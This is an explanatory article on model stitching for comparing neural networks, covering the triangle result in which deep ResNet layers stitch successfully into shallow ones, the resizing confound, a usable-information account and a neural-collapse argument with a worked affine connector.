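# Stitching neural networks at mismatched depths

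## What model stitching is and what it was expected to show about layers

Model stitching is a method for comparing trained neural networks. It joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trainable map, then measures the joined network's accuracy. When that accuracy is close to the second network's own, researchers have often concluded that the layers on either side of the join represent their inputs similarly. Experiments since 2022 have put that conclusion in doubt by showing that a late layer of one network can be successfully joined to a very early layer of another.

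### Layers, activations and residual networks

A neural network computes its answer in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, which becomes the input of the next layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, writes this as a composition of functions, $f = f_m \circ \cdots \circ f_1$, where $f_1$ is the first layer and $f_m$ is the last. The numbers a layer puts out for a particular input are its activations. Recording the activations of D neurons in one layer over N inputs gives a table with N rows and D columns, and most methods of comparing layers start from two such tables.

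In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, the activations form a grid that keeps the layout of the picture. Each position in the grid holds one number per channel, and a channel is the response of one learned filter across the whole grid. Deeper in the network, the grid usually gets coarser and the number of channels grows. A residual network, or ResNet, is a convolutional network that groups its layers into blocks and adds each block's input to the output of that block's convolutions, so each block computes a correction to its input. Stitching experiments on ResNets generally cut between blocks and count each block as one layer.

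The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 color photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. A common network for it is ResNet-18, which has an initial convolution followed by eight residual blocks in four stages of two. In the usual CIFAR-10 version, the first stage has a 32 by 32 grid with 64 channels. Each later stage halves the grid's width and height and doubles the number of channels, so the last stage has a 4 by 4 grid with 512 channels.

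### The stitched network

The sender is the network that supplies the first layers, and the receiver is the one that supplies the last layers; both words come from Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*. Write f for the sender, with m layers, and g for the receiver, with k layers. Both are frozen, meaning that their weights no longer change. Let $f_{\le i}$ stand for the sender's first i layers, $g_{>j}$ for the receiver's layers after layer j, and T for the connector between them. The stitched network is

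$$h(x) = g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x)))$$

An image x goes through the first i layers of the sender, the connector converts the resulting activations into the format of the receiver's layer j, and the rest of the receiver turns them into an answer. The sender's later layers and the receiver's earlier ones are not used. The formula is the same throughout the literature, but the names vary. For example, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls the sender and receiver the "front" and "end" models, and most papers call the connector T the stitching layer.

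Some connector is necessary. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching and also tested it without a connector, and the joined network got more than 99% of images wrong. Nothing makes two separately trained networks order their channels the same way, so channel 12 in one has nothing to do with channel 12 in the other. The connector also has to be weak, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself, which would make any two layers look compatible. The usual compromise is an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a table of weights and adds a constant to each result.

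Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, checked that their connectors were too weak to make up for a poor sender by stitching an untrained network with random weights into a trained receiver. The error was high, especially when many of the layers came from the untrained network. They also found that retraining the receiver's own layers, instead of using a connector, can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

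### Two ways to obtain the connector

Task-loss training picks the connector that makes the stitched network answer correctly:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \, L(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))), \, y)$$

Here y is the correct label and L is a penalty for wrong answers, normally the one used to train classifiers. The error signal travels back through the frozen receiver and changes only the connector. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, used the intact receiver's output probabilities as the target instead of the labels. They also tried the labels and saw no difference that affected their main observations.

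Direct matching ignores the answers and asks the connector to reproduce the activations the receiver normally has at layer j:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \, \| T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x) \|$$

Fitting the connector to match the second network's activations directly needs no labels. If the connector is affine, this is an ordinary least-squares problem, which can be solved in one step without gradual training. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) fits the connector this way on 100 training images, then uses the result as the starting point for task-loss training. Csiszárik and colleagues also start this way, because training from random weights sometimes got stuck at a poor solution.

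A connector that reproduced the receiver's activations perfectly would also give the receiver's accuracy, but a connector can match that accuracy without reproducing the activations. Training on task loss doesn't compare the connector's output with the receiver's normal activations, so any output that leads the later layers to the right class will do. In the 2014 paper, Lenc and Vedaldi define two representations as equivalent when a simple map carries one approximately onto the other, but they train the map on the classification task. Most later work adopted both the training method and the interpretation.

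### Scores and positions

The usual score is relative accuracy, the stitched network's accuracy divided by the intact receiver's. If the receiver classifies 94% of test images correctly and the stitched network 89.3%, relative accuracy is 0.95. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still scores similarity by this ratio, separately for each direction of stitching. Bansal and colleagues prefer the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's.

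Even random guessing earns a relative accuracy above zero. On CIFAR-10 it is right 10% of the time, which gives a relative accuracy of a little over 10%. The baseline is far higher on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that always giving the more common answer there earns a relative accuracy of 87.63%. They report 97% for a deep join between a sender trained on ordinary photographs and a CelebA receiver, which looks less striking against that baseline.

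Relative depth is used to compare layer positions across networks of different lengths. It is a layer's position divided by the number of layers in its own network, i/m for the sender and j/k for the receiver. Backward stitching joins a sender layer to a receiver layer of smaller relative depth, and forward stitching joins it to one of greater relative depth. For example, joining layer 4 of an 8-layer sender to layer 4 of a 16-layer receiver is a backward stitch even though the layer numbers match, because the relative depths are 0.5 and 0.25.

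In self-stitching, the sender and the receiver are the same network, so a mismatched join either repeats layers or skips them. Cutting after layer 6 and re-entering after layer 2 runs layers 3 to 6 twice, while cutting after layer 2 and re-entering after layer 6 skips them. Joining a layer to itself only inserts a connector into an otherwise intact network, so a connector that leaves its input unchanged would work perfectly.

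### A join between unequal shapes

Suppose the sender and receiver are both ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the stitch connects the output of the sender's seventh block to the input of the receiver's second block. This is a long backward stitch, from relative depth 7/8 to 1/8. An image passes through seven blocks of the sender and then the last seven blocks of the receiver.

The sender's activations have 512 channels on a 4 by 4 grid, or 8,192 numbers. The receiver's second block takes 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, or 65,536 numbers. The connector first enlarges the smaller grid eightfold in each direction to match the larger one. Hernandez and colleagues copy each of the 16 cells into an 8 by 8 patch, while Balogh and Jelasity interpolate smoothly between neighbors. A 1x1 convolution then converts the channels by applying the same affine map, from 512 numbers to 64, at every grid position.

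That map has 512 × 64 = 32,768 weights and 64 constants, or 32,832 parameters. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million, so the connector adds about 0.3%. An unrestricted affine map from all 8,192 numbers to all 65,536 would need more than 500 million weights. At first sight, the connector seems a poor way to drive an early layer, because a 1x1 convolution cannot move information from one place in the image to another or restore detail. If the enlargement is done by copying, the receiver gets only 16 distinct columns of numbers, while its own first block would have supplied up to 1,024.

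Vision transformers pose less of a problem because two layers of the same transformer already have outputs of the same shape. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps one list of numbers (a token) per patch. The connector applies the same affine map to every token.

### Early results at matching layers

The first experiments joined layers at the same position in similar networks. Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, as the receiver and replaced its first layers with those of similar networks. One sender had trained on the same data as AlexNet, the ImageNet collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes. Another had trained to recognize scenes from the Places collection, and a third had trained on a mixture of the two. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images that each stitched network misclassified. Intact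 AlexNet misclassifies 43%.

| Join after | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Mixed sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

With the ImageNet sender, little accuracy is lost until the last convolutional layer, where relative accuracy falls to about 0.88, compared with about 0.61 for the Places sender. Even the worst of these results is far better than random guessing among 1,000 classes, which is wrong 99.9% of the time. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers hold generic descriptions of images and later layers become more specific to the task.

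Two groups independently used the method in 2021 and found even smaller losses. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and replaced the first i layers of one with the first i layers of the other, for every i. They tested ResNet-18 at three widths, a 164-layer ResNet, a small plain convolutional network and a vision transformer. The error rose by no more than about 3 percentage points at any layer. They called this property stitching connectivity and conjectured that ordinary training almost always produces networks with it.

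A harder test stitched a normally trained ImageNet network to networks that had learned their features from unlabeled images and used labels only to train a simple classifier on top. The penalty stayed within 5 points. Senders trained on more data even improved a weaker receiver.

Csiszárik and colleagues also stitched pairs of networks that differed in their starting weights. With task-loss training, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 reached near-perfect relative accuracy at most layers and 80% at the worst join, right after the first convolution. Direct matching did clearly worse, and its accuracy collapsed at several layers. At the time this looked like a reason to prefer task-loss training.

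### Why this looked like agreement, layer by layer

Bansal and colleagues considered two possibilities. Networks might be "snowflakes", each solving the task in its own way internally, or they might follow the "Anna Karenina" pattern (after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike), in which successful networks all learn roughly the same internal representations. Their results favored the second possibility, and they wrote that two independently trained networks have essentially equivalent internals.

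The receiver's later layers were frozen and had only processed the receiver's own activations. The connector was too weak to do much beyond relabeling and mixing channels, and random senders failed. So if the receiver still worked, it was reasonable to infer that the sender's layer i already held what the receiver's layer i holds, in nearly the same form. Since the swap succeeded at every i, the two networks seemed to go through the same sequence of steps.

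Stitching also appeared to be insensitive to unimportant differences between networks. Bansal and colleagues compared it with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs relative to one another. Between a ResNet-18 trained without labels and one trained with them, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

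If distant layers hold different information, as is commonly believed, these results suggest a prediction that Hernandez and colleagues stated before testing it. Each sender layer should have one best partner in the receiver, every other receiver layer should score clearly lower, and different sender layers should have different best partners. In a matrix with a row for each sender layer and a column for each receiver layer, accuracy would be high along the diagonal and lower on both sides.

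Stitching only at matching layers cannot test whether those layers correspond. If layer 5 of one network corresponds to layer 5 of another, it must fit there better than layer 2 or layer 7 does. A ResNet-18 has nine places to cut, counting the one after the initial convolution, so two of them give 81 possible joins, and experiments at matching layers cover only nine. High accuracy at those nine joins would be expected if every layer had its own counterpart, but also if a receiver layer worked with almost any trained layer that carried enough information about the image. The random-network control does not separate the two cases. It rules out the possibility that the connector produces the accuracy by itself, but an untrained network is a poor substitute for the wrong layer of a trained one.

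Bansal and colleagues' claim was about networks and how they were trained, so they did not need the other 72 cells. Csiszárik and colleagues tried some mismatched joins as a sanity check in an appendix, but only from earlier layers into later ones, because they considered it questionable to enlarge a coarse grid without additional information. *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2018), an expanded journal version of the 2014 paper, is the exception. It joined all pairs of layers within one network, in both directions, and found that deep layers could stand in for earlier ones but not the other way round. Hernandez and colleagues then filled in the whole matrix for pairs of separately trained ResNets.

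## The experiment in which deep layers fitted into shallow ones

Hernandez and colleagues presented their experiment in 2022 at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS about testing beliefs about deep learning by trying to falsify them. Their paper began as an extension of work by Bansal and colleagues, who had compared layers of the same shape in networks of the same design. Hernandez and colleagues used a connector that could also resize its input, which let them join any layer of one ResNet to any layer of another.

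### Sixteen networks and every pair of blocks

The networks were 16 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Each had four stages of one or two residual blocks, which allows 16 designs with between four and eight blocks. Counting each convolution and the final classifier as a layer, the networks were ten to eighteen layers long. Any of the 16 could be the sender and any could be the receiver, which makes 256 ordered pairs. For each pair, Hernandez and colleagues joined every residual block of the sender to every residual block of the receiver, training a new connector each time for four epochs (passes through the training images).

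The 16 designs have 96 blocks between them, which gives 96 × 96 = 9,216 stitched networks. Most of these are unlike any network stitched before. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that when the layers match, the connector can be folded into the layer next to it, so the stitched network has the same architecture as the two originals. Joining mismatched layers changes the length. With two eight-block networks, sending the output of block 7 in one into the other just after block 1 gives a network of 14 blocks, and the reverse join gives a network of two, although both sets of weights were trained in networks of eight.

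### The triangle

Hernandez and colleagues found accuracy near 90% whenever the receiver layer's relative depth was no greater than the sender layer's. They had predicted that each sender layer would match only one receiver layer. The simplified table shows the pattern for a pair of eight-block networks, with sender layers as rows and receiver layers as columns. "Both" marks the joins where they predicted accuracy near 90% and found it, "found" marks those where they found it without predicting it, and "low" marks lower accuracy.

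| Sender | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | low | low | low | low | low | low | low |
| 2 | found | both | low | low | low | low | low | low |
| 3 | found | found | both | low | low | low | low | low |
| 4 | found | found | found | both | low | low | low | low |
| 5 | found | found | found | found | both | low | low | low |
| 6 | found | found | found | found | found | both | low | low |
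| 7 | found | found | found | found | found | found | both | low |
| 8 | found | found | found | found | found | found | found | both |

The diagonal is high in both the expected pattern and the triangle, which is why experiments at matching layers had not revealed the problem. The 28 backward stitches, below the diagonal, also work. The bottom row shows that the sender's last block works with every receiver position, and the leftmost column shows that the receiver's first position works with every sender block. The triangle has 36 high cells instead of the expected eight, so high accuracy no longer identifies a single counterpart for each layer.

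With networks of equal length, "no deeper than the sender layer" could refer to the layer's number or to its relative depth. Hernandez and colleagues separated the two by pairing a ResNet-18, which has eight blocks, with a ResNet-34, which has sixteen. They found that the boundary followed relative depth. Block 4 of the ResNet-18 is halfway through its network, so it should work at the ResNet-34's first eight positions if relative depth sets the boundary, but only at the first four if layer numbers do. In the other direction, block 8 of the ResNet-34 should work only up to block 4 of the ResNet-18 if relative depth sets the boundary, but everywhere in it if layer numbers do.

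These pairs barely separate relative depth from stage, which determines the size of a block's grid. Both networks have four stages and halve the grid from each stage to the next. The first three stages end at relative depths of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in the ResNet-18, and at about 0.19, 0.44 and 0.81 in the ResNet-34, so a boundary set by stage would look much like one set by relative depth. The two rules disagree in only a few cells. For example, block 4 of the ResNet-18 and block 8 of the ResNet-34 are both at relative depth 0.5, but the first outputs a 16 by 16 grid and the second an 8 by 8 grid. The ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 pairs are therefore good evidence against a boundary set by layer number, but weaker evidence for one set by relative depth rather than stage.

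The boundary can also be written as a condition on how much processing an image gets. If the sender contributes a fraction i/m of its layers and the receiver contributes the remaining 1 − j/k of its own, then

$$\frac{i}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{j}{k}\right) \ge 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \frac{j}{k} \le \frac{i}{m}$$

The joins worked when the image passed through at least one full network's worth of layers. Repeating some of the work did little harm, but skipping some of it lowered accuracy. Lenc and Vedaldi had seen this asymmetry inside a single network in 2018. The 2022 experiment showed it between separately trained networks, across many combinations of length.

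### What the triangle does to the idea of similarity

Block 8 of one network works in place of block 1 of the other, but block 1 does not work in place of block 8. Similarity in the ordinary sense is symmetric, since if layer A is like layer B, then B is like A. Stitched accuracy off the diagonal, where the layers come from different depths, therefore can't be a measure of similarity in that sense.

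Bansal and colleagues had listed asymmetry among the advantages of stitching. They called a representation "at least as good" as a network's first layers if it could replace them without hurting performance. They wanted to rank representations, so that features learned from more data could count as better versions of those learned from less. By this definition, the triangle means that a deep layer is at least as good as a shallow one for classifying images. This is to be expected, because the network has done most of the classifying by the time it reaches the deep layer.

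Under this reading the method still works, but it shows less than it was supposed to. Near-perfect scores also appear at mismatched layers, where nobody would claim equivalence. The near-perfect scores at matching layers therefore support only the claim "at least as good for the task", which is much weaker than "essentially equivalent".

### The untrained controls

Bansal and colleagues had run a check with randomly initialized networks at matching layers. Hernandez and colleagues extended it to the whole matrix of layer pairs. Untrained networks did much worse than trained ones in most cells, but stitches involving untrained networks also reached high accuracy in the corners.

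A stitched network can succeed in a corner even if its untrained part does very little useful processing. In one corner, an untrained sender is cut after its first block and joined near the start of a trained receiver. One block of random filters scrambles an image without destroying much of the information in it, and nearly all of the receiver's trained layers are still there to process the result. In the opposite corner, almost all of a trained sender is joined to the last layers of an untrained receiver. The sender's late activations already separate the classes well, so the connector only has to arrange them so that the few remaining random layers produce the right answers.

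A high score from trained networks therefore means less in cells where the control also scores high. In the middle of the triangle, the same kind of connector works between trained networks but fails with untrained ones, so the accuracy there must come from something the networks learned in training. The control does not show what that is, or whether the sender supplies what the receiver's earlier layers would have supplied.

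### Two explanations

Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that deep layers retain more than researchers had supposed. A late block might still carry the edges, colors and textures that an early block computes, in a form that an affine map can recover. The connector would then give the receiver roughly its usual input. In a variant of this idea, the receiver may need only information about the image's class, not the detail. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, later gave this variant striking support by stitching even clustered random noise into trained image classifiers.

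The other explanation is that the connector produces activations that differ from the receiver's normal ones but happen to lead to the same answers. Hernandez and colleagues state this hypothesis in their abstract, and they tested it by measuring the squared error between the connector's output and the receiver's normal activations. They concluded that stitching "may not necessarily always be an accurate measure of similarity".

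The explanations partly overlap. If the connector passes on only class information, its output must be abnormal, because normal activations in an early layer also encode where the edges are and what color the background is. The explanations differ on whether the connector recovers this detail.

In the longest joins, the connector cannot recover the fine detail that the receiver's first block would have supplied, however much the sender's late block has retained, because enlarging a 4 by 4 grid by copying gives the receiver only 16 distinct columns of numbers. The receiver therefore reaches its answer without that detail. In shorter joins, such as one from block 3 to block 2 of a ResNet-18, the grids differ by a single halving. Recovery remains possible there, and only measurement can show how close the connector comes to it.

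### The resizing confound

A backward stitch between stages enlarges the grid by copying each cell into a patch, which loses nothing. A forward stitch between stages shrinks the grid, which merges neighboring cells and loses the differences between them. This loss could make forward stitches worse even if depth had no effect. It is hard to avoid in networks with at most two blocks per stage, because any forward stitch within one such network that skips more than one block has to shrink the grid.

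The amount of information that can pass through the connector doesn't explain the asymmetry by itself, because the backward connector also has a narrow point. In the longest joins in a ResNet-18, it starts with 16 cells of 512 channels and must reduce each cell to the 64 channels of the early layer, which leaves 16 × 64 = 1,024 independent numbers. A forward connector that shrinks the grid first also ends up with 1,024 numbers, in 16 cells of 64 channels, and mixing those into 512 channels adds no information.

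A late block's output already contains the combined evidence for each class, so compressing it to 64 well-chosen mixtures of its channels can keep what the task needs. An early block's output contains local detail, and averaging it over an 8 by 8 patch blurs that detail before any later layer can combine it into shapes. The confound therefore mainly affects the low scores above the diagonal, and it does not explain why the backward joins succeed.

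Balogh and Jelasity later tested this directly by building a ResNet without pooling layers, so that every layer's grid had the same size, and stitching it to itself. Distant layers still joined with high accuracy under task-loss training, so resizing does not explain the high scores between them. It is a separate question how much of the drop in accuracy in forward stitches comes from shrinking the grid, and the answer also depends on the kind of connector used to shrink it.

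### How far the result reaches

The 256 pairs make it unlikely that the triangle was an accident of one or two networks. They are weaker evidence about neural networks in general, because all of the senders and receivers were small ResNets trained on the same 50,000 photographs to tell apart the same ten classes. Having only ten classes also makes the task unusually easy. Naming one of ten equally likely classes takes about 3.3 bits, compared with about 10 bits for one of ImageNet's 1,000, so a sender's last block has to pass very little information through the connector for the receiver to answer correctly.

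The high accuracies in the matrix are more reliable than the low ones because the connectors were trained for only four epochs. If a connector reaches 90% in that time, a good connector exists, and longer training could only strengthen the point. If it fails, the layers may be incompatible or the training may have stopped too soon.

Later experiments removed several of these limits. Balogh and Jelasity trained their CIFAR-10 connectors for 30 epochs and found high accuracy between distant layers in vision transformers as well as ResNets. They also stitched a small vision transformer to itself on ImageNet, where five epochs of training produced high scores between distant layers, extending the finding beyond convolutional networks and ten classes. Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, used nonlinear connectors to join very early layers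 to very late ones, in the low half of the matrix, even across architectures. On ImageNet, some of these networks came close to the accuracy of the originals. The boundary in the 2022 matrix therefore depends partly on how powerful the connector is.

In the small ResNets, a shallow receiver layer was the easiest kind to stitch into, since it worked with every sender layer, but in a much larger network the same position can be the hardest to train. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) examined large vision models trained on broad collections of images, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, and found that task-loss training failed sharply when the join was at a shallow layer. The suggested cause is that the error signal has to travel back through many frozen layers to adjust the connector, and in a large model it may not lead the connector to a good solution. Fitting the connector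 to match features first, then training it on the task, gave much better results. A low score at a shallow join in a large model may therefore reflect the training method more than the layers.

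## Why class information can be enough to drive a shallow layer

Information theory seems to predict the opposite of the triangle that Hernandez and colleagues found. Within one network, the seventh block computes its output from the output of the first. The first block's activations must therefore contain everything that the seventh block's activations reveal about the image. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state the general rule, known as the data processing inequality:

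$$I(t(X); Y) \le I(X; Y)$$

Here I(X; Y) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and t is any computation on X. The result, t(X), cannot contain more information about Y than X does.

Affine connectors between small ResNets convert a deep layer's activations into a shallow layer's better than they convert shallow to deep. This is the opposite of what the network's structure suggests, because the blocks between the two layers already convert shallow activations into deep ones, and they discard detail that converting back would seem to need.

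### What a working join requires

The inequality concerns only what the sender's activations contain. For a stitched network to answer correctly, those activations must hold the information that determines the label. For each possible answer, there must also be some set of activations, at the layer where the receiver takes over, that leads the receiver to that answer. Finally, the connector must be able to map the sender's activations to the set that leads to the correct answer.

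A network small enough to check by hand shows how one of these conditions can hold without another. Its input is a pair of numbers (a, b), each +1 or −1, and the label is whether they are equal. The shallow layer holds the pair itself. The deep layer holds the product ab, which is +1 when the numbers are equal and −1 when they differ, and the network classifies the input by the sign of ab.

An affine connector that turns z into (1, z) can stitch the deep layer into the shallow one. It turns +1 into (1, 1) and −1 into (1, −1). The network then multiplies the two numbers in each pair and gets +1 and −1 back, so every answer is right. The connector doesn't always recover the original pair, since the input (−1, −1) becomes (1, 1), but the answer depends only on the product.

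In the other direction, the connector would have to compute whether a and b are equal from a weighted sum of the two plus a constant. Such a sum can have the right sign for at most three of the four inputs. An affine map therefore cannot extract the label from the shallow layer, even though that layer holds all the information about it.

Image classifiers are a less clear-cut case, but the same conditions apply. A late block of a good CIFAR-10 network still holds nearly all the label information, since the network classifies more than 90% of images correctly. A backward connector only has to distinguish ten groups of activations and produce a suitable input for each. Such inputs exist at every layer of the receiver, because the intact receiver correctly classifies images from every class, and the activations from any of those images would work. A forward connector, by contrast, has to do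 in one affine step what several nonlinear blocks normally do.

Xu and colleagues give a way to measure the difference between holding information and being able to use it. They restrict attention to a chosen family of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, and define usable information as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is the lowest average loss any predictor in the family can reach without seeing X, and the second is the lowest with X. If the family contains every possible function, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only simple functions, computation can increase usable information. The paper's example is an encrypted message. Given unlimited computation, the encrypted and plain texts carry the same mutual information with any label, but a language-processing program can predict the label far more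 easily from the plain text.

The layers of a classifier act somewhat like decryption, in that they put the class information already in an image into a form that a linear map can extract, without adding to it. An affine connector benefits when the layers before the join have already done this.

### A theory of perfect stitching

Almudévar and Ortega apply this idea to stitching in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. Let $Z_1$ be the sender's activations, $Z_2$ the receiver's normal activations at the join, and Y the label. They call $Z_1$ perfectly stitchable into $Z_2$ if some connector gives the stitched network the same loss as the intact receiver. They then argue that, if the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of $Z_2$, perfect stitchability is equivalent to

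$$I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = 0$$

The condition means that someone who knew $Z_1$ would learn nothing more about the label from $Z_2$. It does not require $Z_1$ to contain $Z_2$'s other information about the image.

The proof that sufficient label information makes stitching possible assumes connectors that can approximate any function. The converse, that stitchability implies sufficient label information, can fail. Suppose the label is a coin toss, and each of two layers holds a copy of the result with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The first layer stitches perfectly into the second without any change, because both predict the coin equally well. But the second layer still adds information about the label, because the copies are right 98.8% of the time when they agree, compared with 90% for one copy alone. The equivalence does hold when each layer's activations completely determine the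 label, which is nearly the case in a network that classifies its training images without error.

If $Z_1$ determines the label, no other layer can add information about it, so in theory every layer stitches perfectly into every other. With unrestricted connectors, all 64 cells in the matrix for two eight-block networks would be high. Since the shallow layers contain the necessary label information, the low values in the triangular pattern reflect limits on the connector or its training.

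Almudévar and Ortega use a single network layer to illustrate that stitching can work in only one direction. The layer itself is a connector from its input to its output, but they add that a connector in the reverse direction probably fails, because most layers lose information that cannot be restored. This doesn't follow from their own definition, which concerns information about the label. If a layer discards the color of the grass behind a cat, the reverse connector only needs to produce activations that make the later layers output "cat", as the toy network's connector did for its two answers. It can do this without restoring the color. Their remark would hold for a layer that loses label information, or for a stricter notion in the same paper called representational similarity, where the target is the input image itself.

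Real connectors are limited, so the paper also gives a version of the result for a particular connector family. Take $\mathcal{V}$ to be the receiver's later layers, used either alone or behind any connector in the family. Then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) = \max(0, \; L_{\text{stitched}} - L_{\text{receiver}})$$

where $L_{\text{stitched}}$ is the lowest loss that any connector in the family achieves and $L_{\text{receiver}}$ is the intact receiver's loss. The left side is the label information that $Z_2$ offers beyond $Z_1$, as far as these predictors can use it. The equation follows almost directly from how the family is defined, so it is better read as a translation of the stitching penalty into information terms than as a prediction of which joins will work. But it makes plain that a stitching score belongs to two layers and a connector family together. A richer family can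 only lower the best achievable loss, which fits Traft's success in joining very early layers to very late ones with nonlinear connectors.

Almudévar and Ortega tested their ideas on 12,459 pairs of layers, from 314 pairings of networks. The networks were five fully connected designs and six small convolutional ones, each trained on five image datasets, plus three ResNets trained on ImageNet. In each pairing, they compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other. They never joined a fully connected network to a convolutional one.

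For each pair of layers, they trained connectors in both directions and took the difference in relative accuracy. The differences peaked at zero but had heavy tails, so stitching often worked much better in one direction than the other. They attribute the peak to neighboring layers that are nearly identical, and the tails to information loss. They did not sort the pairs by depth, so the distribution shows that asymmetry is common but not whether deep-into-shallow is the easier direction. If information loss explains the asymmetry, deep-into-shallow should be harder, but Hernandez and colleagues found the opposite in small ResNets.

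### From class means to any target

Something as weak as an affine map is enough for a backward stitch partly because of how a classifier arranges its late activations. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets, continuing long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on their training images. They recorded the activations just before the final classifier and found a pattern they named neural collapse.

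In neural collapse, the activations for all training images of one class converge toward a single point, the class mean. Measured from their common center, the class means also approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two of K classes. For three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and for four a regular tetrahedron. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) summarizes theoretical work showing that this arrangement minimizes the training loss in simplified models and is also optimal in ResNets and transformers.

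The next step is elementary linear algebra rather than a result from the stitching literature. Call K points affinely independent if none of them lies in the flat space that passes through the others. Three points are affinely independent if they are not on one line, and four if they are not in one plane. The means in a fully collapsed layer always satisfy this. Let $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ be the sender's class means, and let $t_1, \dots, t_K$ be any target activations in the receiver's layer. The connector has to satisfy

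$$A\mu_c + b = t_c \quad \text{for every class } c$$

where A is its table of weights and b its constants. Put a 1 at the end of each mean and stack the results as the columns of a matrix M. The columns are linearly independent exactly when the means are affinely independent. In that case M has a left inverse $M^{+}$, with $M^{+}M = I$, and

$$[A \;\; b] = [t_1 \;\cdots\; t_K]\, M^{+}$$

solves all K equations at once. The targets can be anything. For example, $t_c$ could be the receiver's own activations for one correctly classified photograph of class c. The connector would then replace every cat with the same cat, every dog with the same dog, and so on, and the receiver would classify them correctly from any layer, however shallow.

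Suppose the sender's deep layer has two neurons and the receiver's shallow layer has three, with these means and targets:

| Class | Mean in the deep layer | Target in the shallow layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1) | (5, 0, 2) |
| Dog | (1, 3) | (1, 4, 2) |
| Ship | (1, 1) | (1, 2, 6) |

Going from ship to cat raises the first deep neuron by 2 and has to change the output by (4, −2, −4), so each unit of that neuron must contribute (2, −1, −2). Going from ship to dog raises the second neuron by 2 and has to change the output by (0, 2, −4), so each unit of that one must contribute (0, 1, −2). The constants then have to be (−1, 2, 10) to put ship in the right place. The connector is

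$$T(z_1, z_2) = (2z_1 - 1, \;\; -z_1 + z_2 + 2, \;\; -2z_1 - 2z_2 + 10)$$

Putting in (3, 1) gives (5, 0, 2), as required, and the other two means also land exactly on their targets.

If the ship mean were at (2, 2) instead, it would lie halfway between the cat and dog means. Any affine map that sent cat and dog to their targets would then send ship to the point halfway between those targets, (3, 2, 2), regardless of where the ship target was. This is why the means have to be affinely independent.

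### Scatter, grids and the middle of the triangle

The derivation assumes that every image of a class produces the same activations. Real activations scatter around the class mean, and the connector passes that scatter to the receiver. In the example, a cat image with deep activations (3.2, 1.3) comes out as (5.4, 0.1, 1.0), three times as far from the target as the deep activations were from the mean. The stitched network still answers correctly if the receiver gives the same answer everywhere within that distance of the target. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that, in practice, variability within each class shrinks but does not vanish, even in the deepest layers. Papyan and colleagues also measured collapse on training images, and when a network misclassifies some test images, the late activations of those images must stray further from the class means.

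Task-loss training partly offsets this. It doesn't have to reproduce the receiver's normal activations, so it can find targets around which the receiver tolerates a lot of scatter.

Convolutional connectors add a more serious complication because they apply the same affine map at every grid position. In the long ResNet-18 join from block 7 to block 2, each of the sender's 16 cells becomes a uniform patch, so the connector can produce at best a coarse mosaic for each class.

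With ten classes and 16 cells, there are 160 class means, one for each class in each cell. The sender's 512 channels have room for up to 513 affinely independent points, so one map could in principle send each mean to a separately chosen target, which would allow any mosaic for each class. But nobody has shown that the means are affinely independent. If a class produces much the same activations in every cell, its mosaic will be nearly uniform. In a ResNet, the final classifier receives activations averaged over the whole grid, so collapse there does not mean that each cell has collapsed. Linear algebra therefore cannot guarantee that a long convolutional join will work. The join also requires the receiver to respond correctly to mosaics of this kind, which only experiments can establish.

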